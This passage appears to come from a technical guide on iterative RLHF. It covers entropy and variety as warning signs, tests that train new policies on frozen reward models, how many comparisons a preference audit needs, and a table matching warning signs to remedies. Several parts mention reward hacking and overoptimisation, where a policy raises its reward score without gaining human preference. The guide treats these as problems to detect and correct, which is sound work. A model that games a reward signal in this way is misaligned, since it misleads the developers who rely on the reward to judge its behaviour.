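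Entropy can still be useful within a single training run. In *Search-E1* (2026), three measures of variety closely tracked token entropy during one round of training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Developers who confirm a similar relationship in their own runs could use token entropy as a low-compute warning that variety is falling.

Most prompts in preference collection have no single correct answer, so pass@k needs a substitute. One option is to sample 16 responses to each of a fixed set of prompts every round, sort them by approach, and count the approaches people judge good. Counting distinct words isn't enough, since *DIVE* increased the variety of wording in mathematics solutions without increasing the number of problems solved in 50 attempts.

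### Training a new policy on an old reward model

A reward model can work well for the policy it was trained alongside but poorly for another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing learned reward models and using each to train new policies from scratch.

One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 2,000 comparisons labeled according to a known reward. The experiment varied how long the original policy trained between batches of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Reward learning was run ten times for each setting, and five new policies were trained on each reward model. Longer training made the original policy better but the new policies worse.

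In the longest training run, of 8 million steps, most comparisons were between examples of good running, whereas comparisons from 1 million steps of training covered a much wider range. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to good running and so gave poor guidance to a new policy that had not yet learned to run. The narrowing that helped the original policy specialise may have removed the evidence needed to train a new one.

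A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the policy earned rewards for staying in one. With a single reward model, some new policies did much worse than the original, but with the average of five, every new policy did at least as well as its original. In a simpler grid task, longer training didn't make the new policies noticeably worse.

Language models may be less vulnerable than HalfCheetah because a new policy normally starts from a competent reference policy. Developers who restart from the reference policy each round already run a version of this test. Those who continue from the latest policy could run it every few rounds by training a copy of the reference policy on the frozen reward model and having people compare its outputs with the latest policy's.

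A short test can miss problems that appear only with longer training. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on repaired reward functions were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But the glucose policy deteriorated when it trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair.

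A reward model can also pass the test without having learned the true reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a grid task in which policies trained on the true and learned rewards did almost equally well, although the two reward functions differed. In a new environment, the learned reward would have led a policy to an object that destroyed its goal. The test should therefore include prompts unlike those used in training.

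### How many comparisons an audit needs

Suppose developers suspect that people prefer careful responses, which the policy now rarely gives. They want to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split, using a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. This means a 5% chance of a false alarm if people have no preference, and an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it is real. The number of comparisons they need is approximately

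$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}\right)^2}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 194.$$

With the misled policy at β = 0.5, only 9.5 of every 1,000 routine pairs contain one careful response and one of another kind. Collecting 194 such pairs would take about 20,000 routine labels, while an audit that selects them deliberately needs 194 labels.

| How often people prefer the neglected kind | Labels in a directed audit | Labels if developers rely on routine pairs |
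|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | About 82,000 |
| 60% | 194 | About 20,000 |
| 88% | 12 | About 1,300 |

Developers could sample the neglected responses from the reference policy. It gives careful responses 10% of the time, so they would need to generate and sort about 1,940 responses to find 194 careful ones. If the reference policy also rarely gives such responses, another model or a person could write them, though labelers might then react to differences in style.

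Each comparison should use a different prompt, since 194 comparisons spread over ten prompts give much less independent evidence. Even if the labels split evenly, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a small preference could remain. Auditing many kinds at once also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which is 40% for ten independent tests at the 5% level. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% for each test reduces that chance to about 5% but requires about 330 comparisons per kind instead of 194.

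Developers can add the audit's comparisons to the training data afterwards, but they then need new ones for the next audit.

### From warning signs to remedies

In the table, "tested" means that the remedy helped in an experiment on a similar situation. The experiments didn't test whether each warning sign reliably identifies its cause, so developers should treat the matched cause as a first guess.

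| Warning sign | Likely cause | First remedy | Evidence for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind of prompt disappears from the batch | Users with those requests have left | Reserve part of each batch for fixed prompts | Inferred |
| A kind of response disappears, and an audit finds that people prefer it | The policy has stopped sampling it | Draw one response in each pair from the reference policy | Inferred from theory and worked examples |
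| Accuracy falls on new on-policy pairs but not on the fixed set | The policy has moved beyond the reward model's data | Label the latest responses and retrain | Tested with people by Bai and colleagues |
| Accuracy falls on the fixed set but not on new pairs | Retraining has displaced earlier judgments | Pool old and new comparisons | Tested in simulation by Wolf and colleagues |
| The reward score rises but human preference doesn't | Overoptimisation | Retrain the reward model and restart the policy | Tested in simulation by Wolf and colleagues |
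| Average quality rises but good approaches disappear | Training favours answers that are already common | Reward variety directly | Tested on graphs by Nicolicioiu and colleagues |
| New policies do badly on a frozen reward model | The reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar behaviour | Average several reward models | Tested in a grid task by McKinney and colleagues |
| The reward model still contradicts the audit labels after retraining | It can't represent the difference | Use a larger reward model | Inferred |
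| A better-informed check contradicts the labels | Labelers share a bias | Give labelers checked answers | Inferred |

Another possible remedy for displaced judgments is to penalize the policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) notes that the current policy generates the reward model's training data, and proposes a penalty based on how sensitive the reward model's parameters are to retraining.

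Falling accuracy on new pairs may also just mean that the responses have become harder to tell apart. Having two people label the same pairs helps check this. If they agree 60% of the time and their errors are independent, no reward model can match an individual's labels more than about 72% of the time. A reward model at 70% would then have little room to improve on those pairs, even if it makes many errors on responses the policy no longer gives.
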